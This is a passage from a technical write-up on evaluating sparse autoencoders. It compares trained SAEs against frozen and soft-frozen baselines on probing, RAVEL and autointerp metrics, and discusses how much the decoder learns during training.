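| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 on probing comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the 0.73 on RAVEL from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on both tasks. Across two architectures, three layers and five kinds of frozen SAE, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL, with only three seeds each.

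Probing and autointerp don't use the decoder, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn everything these metrics measure. The relevant control for them is an SAE with a frozen encoder, which does clearly worse. Its probing score drops by 0.083 with one latent and by 0.118 with five. With five latents, it is still about two-thirds of the way from guessing to the trained SAE's score, much like Chanin's random SAE. On autointerp, only about 30% of its latents score above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averages 0.90.

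RAVEL uses the decoder, and completely freezing the decoder lowers the score from 0.720 to 0.554. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, the frozen SAEs score much closer to the fully trained ones, but the fully trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53 there, and an edit that changed nothing would score 0.5. RAVEL probably can't distinguish good SAEs from bad ones in those settings, so the near-tie isn't evidence about what the SAEs have learned.

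The frozen decoder in the table starts with some information about the model, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. When the directions are drawn uniformly instead, explained variance falls from 0.570 to 0.430 and the probing score at k = 1 falls from 0.692 to 0.669.

### How random a soft-frozen decoder is

The soft-frozen decoder is the baseline that does best on RAVEL, and Korznikov and colleagues describe its directions as nearly random. They calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given feature's exact direction is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. This is correct but doesn't rule out a close approximation. Suppose a latent starts at direction $u$, and $f$ is a feature perpendicular to it. The latent may move to

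$$w = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,f$$

which has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its start, as required, but also a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a latent at 0.6 has learned a great deal. Several latents can also work together. If four of them lean towards the same feature from unrelated starting points, the random parts partly cancel, and their sum has a similarity of 0.83 with it.

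Korznikov and colleagues tried stricter limits, which allows a rough check of whether the SAEs use this freedom. The last row is the frozen decoder with uniformly drawn directions, which are how the soft-frozen ones start:

| Lowest similarity allowed with the start | Highest possible similarity with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
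| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The paper concludes that probing and RAVEL scores are largely stable as the limit on decoder movement tightens. But the RAVEL score falls at every step, and most sharply when the decoder can't move at all. Much of the learning seems to happen through small decoder movements. Probing scores show no clear trend, as expected, because probing ignores the decoder.

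A soft-frozen SAE is probably closer to a briefly trained SAE than to a random one. Korznikov and colleagues found that when an ordinary JumpReLU SAE had completed 10% of its training, or 50 million tokens, the similarities to the starting directions were concentrated near 0.8. Explained variance had reached 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end. In the SAEBench checkpoints, many metrics had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens.

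The directions keep improving after that. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compares the decoders of SAEs trained with different seeds. On a small model trained on arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the decoders became more alike for over 1,000 epochs, ending at 2.44 times the similarity of random decoders. On Pythia-410M, well-trained SAEs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level. A metric that levels off as early as reconstruction does would not detect this improvement.

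This weakens the frozen baselines as evidence that SAEs learn nothing, a claim Korznikov and colleagues don't make, but the baselines are still a useful warning about rankings. A soft-frozen JumpReLU SAE explains as much variance as a fully trained ReLU SAE, so someone who ranked SAEs by reconstruction would value a change of architecture as much as letting the decoder learn freely.

### Tasks on which trained SAEs clearly win

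Some tests do separate trained SAEs from the frozen baselines, though nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of the frozen-baseline results. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites work by Makelov and colleagues on indirect object identification, where a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, Mary. When researchers tried to control the answer by changing only a few latents, an SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. This is consistent with the fully frozen decoder's drop on RAVEL.

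The review also notes a large gap on chess between SAEs on a trained model and SAEs on a random one. Researchers know what is on every square, so they can check whether latents represent it. Board games are a useful compromise between the two kinds of test, because the network is real but much of the ground truth is known.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE latents to match corresponding items, for example in formal mathematics, and compares them with a random encoder of the same width and sparsity. The trained SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons. On formal mathematics, it led by 0.10 to 0.55 in mean reciprocal rank, a score that is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. This gap leaves far more room to distinguish architectures than single-latent probing does, but beating a random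 encoder doesn't show whether the task would rank architectures correctly.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new architecture and checking the gaps on each metric. Evaluators could also use those gaps to judge how large an architecture's lead is. On single-latent probing, learning the encoder adds 0.083 to BatchTopK's score, so a lead of 0.01 is about 12% of that gain. On explained variance, the same lead would be under 3% of the gain from learning the encoder.
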